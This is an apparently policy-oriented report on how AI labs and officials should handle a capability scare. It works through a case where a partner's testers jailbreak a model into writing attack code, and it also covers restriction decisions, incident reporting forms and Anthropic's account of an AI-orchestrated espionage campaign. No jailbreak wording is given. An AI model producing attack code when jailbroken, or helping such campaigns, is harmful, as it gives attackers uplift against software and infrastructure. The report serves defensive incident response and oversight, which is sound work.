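The lab has a 90 per cent chance of repeating the result if the hazard is serious and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't, because some alarming reports depend on a lucky attempt or a grading mistake. Next, the lab compares the model with public tools. A seriously dangerous model would have an 80 per cent chance of beating them, since 20 test programs might fail to reveal its advantage. The chance would be 10 per cent for a model that isn't seriously dangerous.

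| Evidence | Weight if serious | Weight if not serious | Chance that the hazard is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message only | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Lab repeats the result | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | 0.09 / 0.27 = 33% |
| It then beats public tools | 0.09 × 0.80 = 0.072 | 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.018 | 0.072 / 0.090 = 80% |
| It does not beat public tools | 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.018 | 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.162 | 0.018 / 0.180 = 10% |

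In the worked case, the lab repeats the result at 14:25, and the probability rises to 33 per cent. At 14:50 a rival's public model solves the same three programs, and the probability falls back to 10 per cent. The remaining risk is mostly that the model can do something worse than anything in the partner's test.

The calculation assumes that the two tests are independent, given whether the hazard is serious. If a second team at the lab reran the same requests on the same programs and also got working code, treating this as new evidence would raise the probability from 33 to 69 per cent, even though the team would have learned almost nothing. The real tests also share a weakness, because both use the partner's 20 programs. If the three programs that the model solved are unusually easy, that could explain both the repetition and the rival's success. Testing a few harder programs chosen by the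 lab would add more information than rerunning the old ones.

The 20 per cent figure is also questionable, because a competent partner's result will usually repeat whether or not it matters, as the Amazon researchers' jailbreak did. If a harmless result would repeat 60 per cent of the time, repetition raises the probability of a real hazard only from 10 to 14 per cent. Beating public tools would then raise it to 57 per cent, and failing to beat them would lower it to about 4 per cent. Officials should therefore be careful about treating a lab's reproduction of a result as confirmation of danger.

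### When to restrict the model

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is serious, *L* the loss that a restriction would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of the restriction. The lab or the government should restrict the model when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

A restriction inconveniences customers even when the hazard is real, and it may prevent only part of the harm. This rule allows for both, so it sets a higher bar for a suspension than the earlier formula for false alarms and misses. Again with invented numbers, and with total possible harm of 100 units:

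| Step | Cost | Loss avoided if serious | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the makers of similar software | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Block attack-code requests from unvetted users for the weekend | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| Suspend the model for everyone | 50 | 90 | 56% |

At 10 per cent, the warning is worthwhile and the weekend block is barely worthwhile. If the lab had started at 5 per cent, it would also have ended at 5 per cent, and the block would not have been worthwhile.

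At 80 per cent, a suspension would be better than doing nothing but worse than the block. It would avoid 30 more units of loss than the block but add 45 of its own. Officials would have good reason to suspend the model if the lab could not block individual functions, or if the jailbreak was so broad that a block would stop little of the harm. A lab that can offer a working block therefore has a much better argument for staying online than one that can only say the danger is small.

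The rival's equal performance has already lowered the probability, so the lab shouldn't count it again by reducing the avoidable loss on the grounds that attackers could use the rival's model instead.

### Apollo Research's test for an incident

A lab can save time by deciding before a scare what evidence would indicate a hazard. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) sets out Apollo Research's proposal for doing this. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. A broad claim, such as one about cyberattacks, would rest on narrower claims, each supported by test results. An incident would be any event that weakens one of the claims.

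Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't meaningfully help a technical person who isn't a hacker intercept and alter communications at critical infrastructure. If the developer then finds the model guiding someone through such an attack on an electricity substation, that is an incident, even if no power is lost.

Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's definition, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Lab staff may be unable to judge what is plausible if nobody on duty understands, for example, water treatment plants. Nuclear operators already report weakened protections without waiting for harm. In 2024, a Connecticut plant notified the regulator that a backup containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down.

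In the worked case, whether the lab has an incident depends on how it worded its claim. If it had claimed that its safeguards stop users from getting working attack code, it would have an incident at 14:25, when its engineers repeated the result. If it had claimed only that the model gives attackers no more help than public tools do, the comparison at 14:50 would support the claim.

Ortega acknowledges that developers would therefore have a reason to claim as little as possible. He suggests that a government agency could review safety cases before release and insist on certain broad claims. He doesn't say how strong the evidence must be before it "weakens" a claim. Taken literally, the word would cover almost any successful jailbreak. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), which summarizes the same proposal, seems to require stronger evidence, since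 it defines an incident as something that "invalidates" the safety case by weakening a claim. The proposal needs a threshold, such as a repeated result on a task that the lab had said the model couldn't do.

The test results behind each claim would help even without a new law. If a lab has already run older and rival models on a standard set of tasks, it can compare a new result with theirs in minutes. In June, Anthropic could name only one comparable model on the first day. Baselines go out of date quickly, so the lab would have to update them whenever a rival releases a strong model.

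### The dispute over Anthropic's espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic published its account of the hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Security experts disagreed about how much the account proved. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses or fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can search for in their own networks. He also said that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

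Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That would have helped those organisations, but it left everyone else unable to check the report.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, said nobody outside Anthropic knew which tasks the AI had actually sped up, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the output was. Indicators of compromise wouldn't have provided that information. An internet address, for example, can help a victim confirm a break-in, but it doesn't show whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent carried it out.

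Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an example in which the AI worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. At its peak the operation made several requests a second, faster than a person could type them. But ordinary hacking software is also fast, and the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. The speed therefore shows that they had automated the work, but it doesn't show that the AI did it better than existing software would have.

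Klein estimated that without the AI, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people. He also told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework around the AI, and that people did it. Anthropic had good evidence that the misuse was real and had banned the accounts, but it published little that would let outsiders measure the uplift. Its investigation took ten days, and warning likely victims would have been reasonable long before anyone settled how much uplift the AI gave.

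By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing more evidence. Its threat report that month names the malware used in a Russian espionage operation and includes a section headed "Indicators of compromise". The company also reports that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the operating model from the 2025 campaign. If that is right, the original warning was not a false alarm, though critics had good reason to ask for more evidence.

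### What Epoch AI found about Mythos

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, and published its findings on 11 June 2026, the day before the suspension. Anthropic had described a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI assessed the two abilities separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

On an index of about fifteen exploitation benchmarks, the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

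Across 21 organisations, the number of serious software flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so people may have found more flaws because they were looking much harder. When the model examined curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, it found one minor flaw and raised four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

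Epoch AI also explains why some people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally capable. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them. A lab could make either mistake in the first hour and wrongly report that its model offers no uplift.

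Epoch AI's review is a useful guide to what to test first. Earlier models could already find many flaws, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find a simple one is weak evidence of danger. Working exploits for difficult flaws would be more worrying. Epoch AI needed about two months of accumulated evidence to reach these conclusions, so a lab must do most of the work beforehand to make a similar comparison within an hour.

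### Safeguards added because nobody could rule out danger

Developers have sometimes acted on less evidence than this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added its stricter "ASL-3" protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections. But the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on important tests, and Anthropic wrote in its report on the decision that it "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard. It kept the option of removing the protections if later tests cleared the model.

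OpenAI made a similar decision in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk for cybersecurity because the model passed all three of the company's hacking tests. OpenAI called passing them "necessary but not sufficient", since the tests lacked the active defences and clutter of real networks. The previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. On OpenAI's test of consistency, the two models scored 87 and 90 per cent over about a hundred runs each, a gap that chance could easily produce. If that test made the difference, the extra safeguards depended on a very small change in the evidence.

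These decisions were still sensible because the precautions did little harm. Both companies were preparing new releases, so few customers relied on the models yet, and the safeguards' main drawback was that they wrongly blocked some requests. By the decision rule, a 5 per cent chance of avoiding 60 units of loss justifies a precaution that causes less than 3 units of loss, but not a suspension that causes 50. Developers can almost never rule out danger, so being unable to do so can support a safeguard that does little harm but not, by itself, a shutdown.

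### Who should have to prove what

Officials can't easily prove that a model is dangerous, because the lab has the logs and the best place to run tests. If officials had to carry the whole burden of proof, a lab could keep its model online by answering slowly. But the lab can't prove that nobody will ever find a worse use for a jailbreak, and requiring that proof could take every leading model offline.

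A fairer arrangement would make each side responsible for what it can do. The lab should have to produce the evidence quickly, including results that count against it, and whoever wants a burdensome restriction should have to justify it. For a weekend block, it should be enough that nobody can yet rule out serious harm. Before a suspension, officials should say what harm they expect, what evidence they have and what result would change their minds. A restriction based on an hour's evidence should expire after a few days unless officials give reasons for renewing it, because by then both sides will know much more.

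Neither the lab nor the officials are neutral judges, because the lab loses money if its model goes offline and officials may have other reasons for wanting to restrict the company. CNAS proposes that the federal testing centre and the NSA run a standing process to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other companies' models and match the response to the severity. They probably couldn't finish within an hour, but in the worked case they could rerun the tests on Friday evening if the lab gave them the exact requests, the 20 programs, the number of attempts and the failures.

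An outside tester should only have to supply a result that the lab can repeat. The lab can then measure the uplift, which is much harder to do from outside. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, most labs exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which researchers report security flaws. Anthropic now accepts reports about Fable 5 from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't pay for them and the programme covers only cyber jailbreaks.

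## What documents should be ready, and what goes on the first page?

A developer should have four documents ready, which are a file on each model, a one-page notification for officials, a sheet of options for restricting the model, and a numbered log of what the developer has told officials. The first page should list separately what someone has reported, what the developer has confirmed, and what the developer doesn't know. It should also say what officials can ask for and when the next update will come.

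| Document | Owner | Contents | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Head of safety testing for the model | What the model can do, who has access and how the lab can restrict it | Review at every release, change of safeguards or strong new rival, and at least monthly |
| Initial notification | Duty officer who takes calls from officials | One page of facts, gaps, actions and offers | Keep a half-completed copy for each model |
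| Options sheet | Engineer in charge of running the service | Effect, delay and side effects of each restriction | Revise after every drill and every change to the controls |
| Update log | Note-taker whom the incident lead names at the start | Every message to officials, with its number, time and recipients | Start blank, then only add entries |

Job titles will vary, but each document needs one named owner and a deputy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that organisations with prepared playbooks respond better than those that improvise. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper offers no data for this claim, but hospitals have tested something similar.

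### The model file

The basic facts about a model are usually spread over several departments. Sales staff know who the customers are, engineers know which products use the model, and safety staff have the test results. Developers publish some of this in a system card, but the card describes the model at release and rarely explains how the company could cut off users.

In the worked case, the file might contain these entries:

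| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions and products | One version, in one product, unchanged since Tuesday's release |
| Access | About 2 million customers, including 300 organisations vetted for security work |
| Weights | In two data centres; no outside company holds a copy |
| Abilities | Scores on hacking tests, with the number of attempts and refusals |
| Comparison | Scores of four older or rival models on the same tasks |
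| Weak points | Two narrow jailbreaks that testers found before release, both now blocked |
| Records | Requests and answers kept for 30 days, in searchable form |

Each line should show the date somebody last checked it. A wrong entry can do more damage than a blank one. If the file lists one product but engineers have since built the model into another, the lab may tell officials it has restricted all access when it hasn't.

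The file also describes the model's weaknesses, so the lab should limit who can read it. It should keep a copy outside its main network in case the scare turns out to be a break-in. The lab can test the file by giving it to someone who didn't write it and asking for a completed first page in 15 minutes. If that person has to phone a colleague for any information, that information is missing from the file.

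### The options sheet

Officials choosing a restriction need to know what it would stop, how long it would take and whom else it would affect. The delays below are illustrative, so a lab should use times it has measured in drills.

| Restriction | Effect | Delay | Side effects and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one account | Stops one known user | 4 minutes | Alerts the user, who may open another account |
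| Block one function for unvetted customers | Stops most requests of the reported kind | 20 minutes | Refuses some harmless work; a rephrased request may get through |
| Limit the model to vetted customers | Removes almost all unknown users | 1 hour | Cuts off nearly every customer; a vetted user could still misuse the model |
| Block one country | Stops connections from that country's internet addresses | 30 minutes | Users can disguise their location; citizens living elsewhere keep access |
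| Exclude one nationality | Not available | None | The lab would have to check every user's identity first |
| Suspend the model | Stops all use through the lab's service | 10 minutes | Interrupts every customer's work; has no effect on stolen weights |

A lab can limit access by country only roughly, by blocking internet addresses or refusing payment cards from that country, and a determined user can get round both. Neither measure reveals a user's nationality, which the June order was about. The sheet should list the restrictions the lab can't apply, so that officials know before they draft an order that requiring one of them would amount to a full suspension.

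Limiting access by customer works if the lab has already decided whom it trusts, as Anthropic had for Mythos 5. This is harder when the model is sold through other companies' cloud services, because the lab may not know who the final user is. The sheet should list who at each cloud company can apply a restriction and how long that takes.

Blocking one function is usually the least disruptive option. The lab filters out one type of request, such as requests for attack code, and can pass those requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The lab should measure in advance how much harmless work the filter would stop. An official can weigh a figure such as "this blocks about 3 in 100 ordinary coding requests" against a possible hazard far more easily than a statement such as "some customers may notice".

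These entries also give the loss a restriction would avoid and the loss it would cause, which are two of the three quantities in the rule for deciding when to restrict a model. The lab should add who can authorise each step and how long the step would take to reverse.

### What other first reports contain

American nuclear plants use a two-page form, the NRC's *Reactor Plant Event Notification Worksheet* (2024), when they call the regulator's operations centre. It has boxes for the caller's name and call-back number, the time and time zone, the emergency class and a description. The plant also gives its power level at the time of the event and at the time of the call. The second page is mostly for radiation readings, with boxes to tick for whether a release is ongoing or over, and whether it is monitored or unmonitored. The NRC estimates that the form takes 30 minutes.

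British emergency services use a spoken or written message called METHANE, set out in *M/ETHANE* by JESIP, the programme that helps them work together. Staff state whether this is a major incident (M), its exact location (E), the type of incident (T), the hazards (H), safe routes for access and exit (A), the number of people hurt (N) and which emergency services are there or needed (E). If the incident is not a major one, they leave out the M. According to the National Fire Chiefs Council's *Information shared in a commonly understood way*, a fixed order makes people less likely to miss vital information.

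A real message can be very short. The Nottingham Inquiry (2026) displayed one from the June 2023 attacks in the city, which police added to their log at 5:36 am. Under "type of incident", it lists a van driven into pedestrians. Under "hazards", it notes that the van had left the scene, so anyone reading the log could see that the danger had moved.

Hospital staff use SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse who phones a doctor might say that a patient's blood pressure is falling (situation), that he had surgery that morning (background), that he may be bleeding (assessment) and that the doctor should come now (recommendation).

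In the US, the first commander at a fire, flood or similar emergency fills in an incident briefing form, ICS 201, to brief a successor. The form includes a sketch map, a situation summary, objectives, a timed list of actions, an organisation chart and a list of resources ordered.

| Subject | Nuclear form | METHANE | SBAR | ICS 201 | AI first page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | Name, title, call-back number | No heading | No heading | Name and position | Keep |
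| Severity | Emergency class | Major incident, yes or no | Part of assessment | No heading | Keep, as a provisional class |
| Place | Plant and unit | Exact location | No heading | Sketch map | Change to model, version and products |
| Event | Description | Type of incident | Situation | Summary | Keep, but split into reported and confirmed |
| Danger | Radiation released | Known and possible hazards | Assessment | Safety briefing | Keep |
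| Harm to people | Staff exposed | Casualties | Part of situation | Part of summary | Change to known misuse and victims |
| Action so far | Taken and planned | Services present | No heading | Timed list | Keep |
| Action by others | Protection recommended outside the plant | Services required | Recommendation | Resources ordered | Change to what officials can ask for |
| Gaps | "Anything unusual or not understood?" | No heading | No heading | No heading | Keep, and add a list of unknowns |
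| Others told | Yes, no or "will be" | No heading | No heading | No heading | Keep |

In METHANE, "access" means the route by which rescuers can reach the scene, so the AI equivalent is how the government's own testers can get at the evidence. The number of people who can use the model is easy to confuse with this, but it belongs with the description of the model. An AI report doesn't need the map and organisation chart in ICS 201, because they would fill a page without helping anyone decide.

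The cause should not have its own line, because a lab that had to fill it in after an hour would probably guess. The NRC includes causes in the event description, but plant operators often have instruments that point to them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports if they assume somebody has already found the root cause.

None of the four forms has a heading for evidence that would change the assessment or for the time of the next report. Both matter more in a capability scare than in a fire, because the first page will usually be wrong or incomplete.

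### Does a fixed structure help?

The most relevant evidence comes from hospital shift changes, when one doctor hands patients over to another. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) covers children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The hospitals adopted a format called I-PASS: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

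The researchers counted errors at each hospital for six months before the change and six months after it, at the same time of year. They reviewed 10,740 admissions in all.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

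Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. The small changes in unpreventable harm and in handover time could easily be chance. The format did not clearly add time, which is encouraging for a lab that has only an hour.

The study had no comparison group, so something else at the hospitals may have reduced the errors. The steady rate of unpreventable harm counts against that explanation, because a general improvement in patients' health would probably have lowered it too. The hospitals also introduced I-PASS with a two-hour workshop, role-playing, feedback from senior doctors and a poster campaign, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the format itself. A lab that copies the format but skips the training shouldn't expect the same result.

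Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, although that may be chance. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) reported a similar result in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. Eight of nine targeted elements of the written handovers were still better 18 months later, but readmissions within 30 and 90 days did not change significantly.

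People also gradually stop following a format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes this as I-PASS's most evident limitation and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73 to 96 per cent. A lab could likewise build the first page into the software its staff already use for incidents.

The surgical-crisis checklist trial, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2013, had a stronger design. Seventeen operating-room teams from three institutions managed 106 simulated emergencies. Each team used checklists for a randomly chosen half of its emergencies and worked from memory for the rest. The teams missed 6 per cent of the life-saving steps with checklists and 23 per cent without, and every team did better with them. According to Medical Xpress' *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (2013), it is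 unclear whether staff would do as well with real patients.

The checklist trial supports rehearsed lists of actions, such as freezing the logs and checking for other users. I-PASS is more like the first page because it concerns passing information to someone else. But doctors on both sides of an I-PASS handover had learned the format, while an official who has never seen a lab's form may not know where to look, so the lab should agree the layout with officials in advance. No study has tested whether a structured page helps officials judge an AI scare.

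### The first page at 15:00

In the worked case, the complete page would look like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Heading | PROVISIONAL. Message 3, Friday, 15:00 Eastern time |
| Contact | Duty officer's name and direct number, answered all weekend |
| Model | The model released on Tuesday. One product uses it, and about 2 million customers have access. It is running with the same safeguards as during the partner's tests |
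| Class | Second of four: the lab has reproduced the dangerous output. It knows of no use outside the tests |
| Reported | At 14:00 a partner company told the lab and federal officials that its testers had jailbroken the model and got working attack code for 3 of 20 test programs |
| Confirmed | At 14:25 lab staff repeated the test and got working code for 3 of the 20. At 14:50 a rival's public model solved the same 3. A search of 60 per cent of customer traffic since release has found no other account using the method |
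| Unknown | Whether the method works on harder programs or real targets; whether anyone used it in the other 40 per cent of traffic, or with different wording; why the safeguards failed |
| Unusual or not understood | The filter on incoming requests rated all of the partner's requests as harmless |
| Done | The lab has frozen its logs and is still searching them. It has not restricted the model |
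| Officials can ask for | Now: the exact requests, the 20 programs, all results including failures, and an account for their own tests. Within 20 minutes: a block on attack-code requests from unvetted customers. Within 10 minutes: suspension for everyone |
| What would change the assessment | More serious: another account using the method, or working code for a program that rival models cannot solve. Less serious: a complete search that finds nobody, and failure on harder programs |
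| Others told | Partner: yes. Other agencies: no. Press: no |
| Next update | 15:45, or at once if the lab finds another user |

The heading has a number so that officials can tell which message is the latest, and a time zone because they may be in a different one from the developer. The label "Provisional" applies to the whole page. The contact should be someone who can answer questions without interrupting the engineers.

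The model line is based on the nuclear form's two power readings. Officials need to know whether the model is in the same state now as when the testers used it. If the lab had changed a safeguard at 14:40, a government tester who tried the method at 15:10 might fail and wrongly conclude that the report was false.

The class gives the lab and officials a short name for the situation. If they have agreed on what the terms for likelihood mean, the lab can also say how likely it thinks serious harm is.

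Separate lines for "reported" and "confirmed" keep an allegation from being treated as fact when the page passes from one office to another. In the Illinois water pump case, the login from Russia was confirmed but the hacking was only suspected, and a form with both lines might have kept that distinction clear.

The "confirmed" line must include facts that look bad for the lab, so here it says plainly that the model wrote working attack code. Anthropic's first statement in June left out the equivalent fact. The line also gives the extent of the search.

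The unknowns should be listed in order of importance to officials. Whether the model works against a harder target, or whether a second user is involved, could change what officials do that evening, while the reason the safeguards failed matters mainly to the engineers who have to fix them. Each unknown should be specific enough for somebody to check, unlike "the full impact remains unclear."

Under "unusual or not understood", the lab reports an observation it can't yet explain. The filter's mistake may be trivial, or it may mean the filter would also miss other kinds of dangerous request. An official with technical advisers could ask them to look into it.

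The "done" line includes what the lab has *not* done, because officials might otherwise assume that it has restricted the model. A weekend block is only just worthwhile at a 10 per cent chance of serious hazard, on the earlier illustrative figures. The lab could reasonably apply the block without waiting for a request, and it would then move to the "done" line.

The list of things officials can ask for replaces the recommendation in SBAR. A nurse and a doctor both want the patient to recover, but a lab has a financial interest in keeping its model online, so officials may discount its advice. Officials can use a list of working options even if they distrust the lab. Evidence comes first on the list because providing it doesn't affect customers and may make the other steps unnecessary.

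The line on what would change the assessment is similar to the contingency plans in I-PASS. It commits the lab in advance, so if the search finds a second user at 15:20, the lab can't easily argue that this was always likely and doesn't matter. The line should also list results that would lower the alarm, so that officials know what would justify standing down.

The "Others told" line lets an official see who still needs a call. The lab should choose a time for the next update that it can meet. The search should end at about 15:35, and ten more minutes give someone time to read any suspicious log entries before the lab reports them.

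The first page leaves out the wording of the jailbreak. Officials will forward the page to people the lab doesn't know, and anyone who has the exact wording can repeat the attack. The lab should send the wording separately to named testers. Nuclear plants have less need for this precaution, and the NRC uses its forms to prepare public notices on its website.

### When nobody receives the message

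METHANE was already the standard format when a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena at 10:31 pm on 22 May 2017. The bomb killed 22 people and physically injured 237 others, according to a police estimate in the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022). Evidence in ITV News' *Arena inquiry* (2021) indicates that police officers and a paramedic were in the foyer just over 20 minutes after the explosion, but the first firefighters didn't enter the adjoining railway station until 12:49 am. By then, their control room had known of an explosion for two hours and 15 minutes, and rescuers had brought the last living casualty out of the foyer 70 minutes earlier.

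Much of the trouble was that people didn't pass on what they knew:

- Greater Manchester Police did not declare a major incident until the following day, the inquiry heard, as the Jersey Evening Post's *Manchester Arena inquiry examines emergency response to suicide bombing* (2021) reported.
- The force's duty officer declared Operation Plato, the plan for a moving terrorist attack, but did not tell the other services. This is among the 12 key failures in Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing*.
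- The North West Ambulance Service has admitted that it failed to share its situation reports and its own declarations of a major incident.
- British Transport Police control staff had no direct line to the other services. They had to dial 999 and queue with the public, according to The Independent.
- The arena's medical contractor had not trained its staff to send a METHANE message, which *The Saunders report into the Manchester Arena attack* describes as something that would have been hugely valuable.

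The inquiry's chairman, Sir John Saunders, concluded that the joint-working system "almost completely failed" that night, as Professional Security reported. His findings show that a format like METHANE is little use if staff haven't practised it, or if each service keeps its message to itself.

A lab could fail in the same way by sending its page to one agency and assuming the agency will tell the rest. It could also send the page to an inbox nobody monitors, as OpenAI did in Australia. The update log protects against both mistakes if it records who has confirmed receipt.

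| No. | Time | Message | Change from earlier messages | Receipt confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:15 | The lab has the report and is treating it as real | None | 14:17 |
| 2 | 14:30 | Provisional class: dangerous output reproduced | Adds a class | 14:33 |
| 3 | 15:00 | First page | Adds the comparison, the search and the options | 15:04 |
| 4 | 15:45 | Due | | |

The duty officer should send the same page to every recipient at the same time and then phone. On the call, the official repeats back the class, the confirmed facts and the time of the next update, as the incoming doctor does in an I-PASS handover. After ten minutes, the note-taker can see in the log if nobody has confirmed receipt and try another number.

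The lab should send each correction as a new message with its own number. If it finds at 15:20 that one of the three pieces of attack code worked only because of a fault in the test, the new message should state which sentence of message 3 was wrong. If the lab quietly replaced the old page instead, officials who had already passed it to a minister or cabinet secretary would not know they needed to pass on a correction.

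### Do forms hide the unexpected?

People who fill in a form under pressure may complete every line and still miss what matters. A tidy page can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. At some hospitals, I-PASS improved the handovers but not the error rate, so a complete form should not be the goal.

The checklist experiments don't settle the matter. *Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department* (Dryver, Forberg and colleagues, 2021) describes 76 simulations in four emergency departments. Teams with a checklist carried out a median of 86 per cent of the treatments the patient needed, compared with 39 per cent for teams without one. But the diagnosis was clear from the start and the researchers put the right checklist on the screen, whereas a lab in a capability scare is still trying to work out what is wrong.

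The same experiment gives some evidence that checklists don't make people careless. Dryver and colleagues recorded 15 dangerous or inappropriate treatments, and 14 of them came from teams working without a checklist. Teams with checklists seem to have had more attention to spare, at least for familiar problems.

The best way to cover unfamiliar scares is to include the question about anything unusual or not understood from the NRC's *Reactor Plant Event Notification Worksheet* (2000). On that form, a caller who ticks "yes" has to explain in the description, but a tired caller can tick "no" without thinking. The AI version should therefore replace the tick box with a required sentence, even if the sentence is "Nothing so far, but nobody has looked at the agent logs."

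A colleague who didn't write the page should also spend two minutes reading it alongside the original report, looking for what is missing. A reader doing this might have caught the omission in Anthropic's June statement.

One form won't suit every scare, so a lab could keep the same headings throughout and add a few lines for each type. The NRC has separate forms for different facilities. Its *Part 53 Plant Event Notification Worksheet* (2026) is for plants licensed under newer rules, and it has others for fuel facilities and research reactors. For a runaway agent, the lab would add which outside systems the agent reached and whether any copy is still running. For stolen weights, it would add which files the thief took and when. After a theft, most of the options sheet would be useless because the lab can't restrict a copy it doesn't control, and the page should say so.

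Drills can show whether staff use the line for unexpected details. The organiser plants an odd detail in the exercise, such as a log entry from an hour when the model was supposed to be switched off. If the finished page doesn't mention it, the staff need more practice or the form needs changing.

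## How should the briefer state what is uncertain?

The briefer should give the main judgement first, put a number beside any word for probability, and say in a separate sentence how good the evidence is. Intelligence agencies have similar rules, some of which they wrote after serious misunderstandings. Experiments support putting the number directly beside the word, although none tested officials in an emergency.

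### How intelligence analysts brief

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, describes an officer briefing on reconnaissance photographs. The officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, says it is almost certainly military, and adds that the country may extend it. The camera recorded the airfield, so its existence is a fact. Its military purpose is a judgement from evidence, such as the kind of aircraft parked there. Nobody has much evidence about the extension, because the country's leaders may not have decided yet. Kent wanted readers to be able to tell such statements apart.

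American agencies now have formal rules for this in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Five of its rules would suit the lab in the worked case:

| Rule | What the briefer could say at 15:00 |
|---|---|
| Give the main message first | "The partner's result is genuine, but it is very unlikely (about 10 per cent) to give attackers a serious new ability." |
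| Separate facts, assumptions and judgements | "Our staff got working code for 3 of the 20 programs. We are assuming that nobody outside the partner company knows the method." |
| Describe the sources | "Our own staff compared the models, using only the partner's programs." |
| Name the alternatives | "Those three programs may be unusually easy, which would explain why a rival's model solved them too." |
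| Flag changes | "At 14:30 we put the chance of a serious hazard at about one in three. We lowered it because of the rival's result." |

Under the directive, analysts must also explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. If the jailbreak is already circulating online, many more people could use it, and officials would have more reason to want a block that evening. Analysts should mention a source's motive and possible bias, so the briefer should say who ran each test.

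ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. If a company gives officials only a list of facts, they have to estimate the danger themselves, though they know less about the model than the company does. The company's lawyers may still prefer such a list, since nobody can later quote it against the company.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 Kent's office warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

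Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent. The shared wording had kept them from noticing how much they disagreed about the danger.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to fix the meanings. Their first version had 11 levels, which they decided were finer than the evidence could support, so they cut it to five:

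- almost certain (about 93 per cent)
- probable (about 75 per cent)
- chances about even (about 50 per cent)
- probably not (about 30 per cent)
- almost certainly not (about 7 per cent)

They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled that it should never have an adjective. A lab could follow this rule on questions such as who is behind a suspicious account. It could say "It is possible that a foreign government runs this account" to show that it has no useful estimate. It would avoid "a real possibility" because the phrase suggests an estimate without giving one.

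Kent also noticed that a word can be correct and still mislead. Calling an event with a 30 per cent chance "improbable" can make it sound safe to ignore, even when it would be very serious. In the worked case, a 10 per cent chance of serious harm is enough, on the earlier illustrative figures, to justify warning software makers, but a busy official may stop listening at "very unlikely".

### The American and British scales

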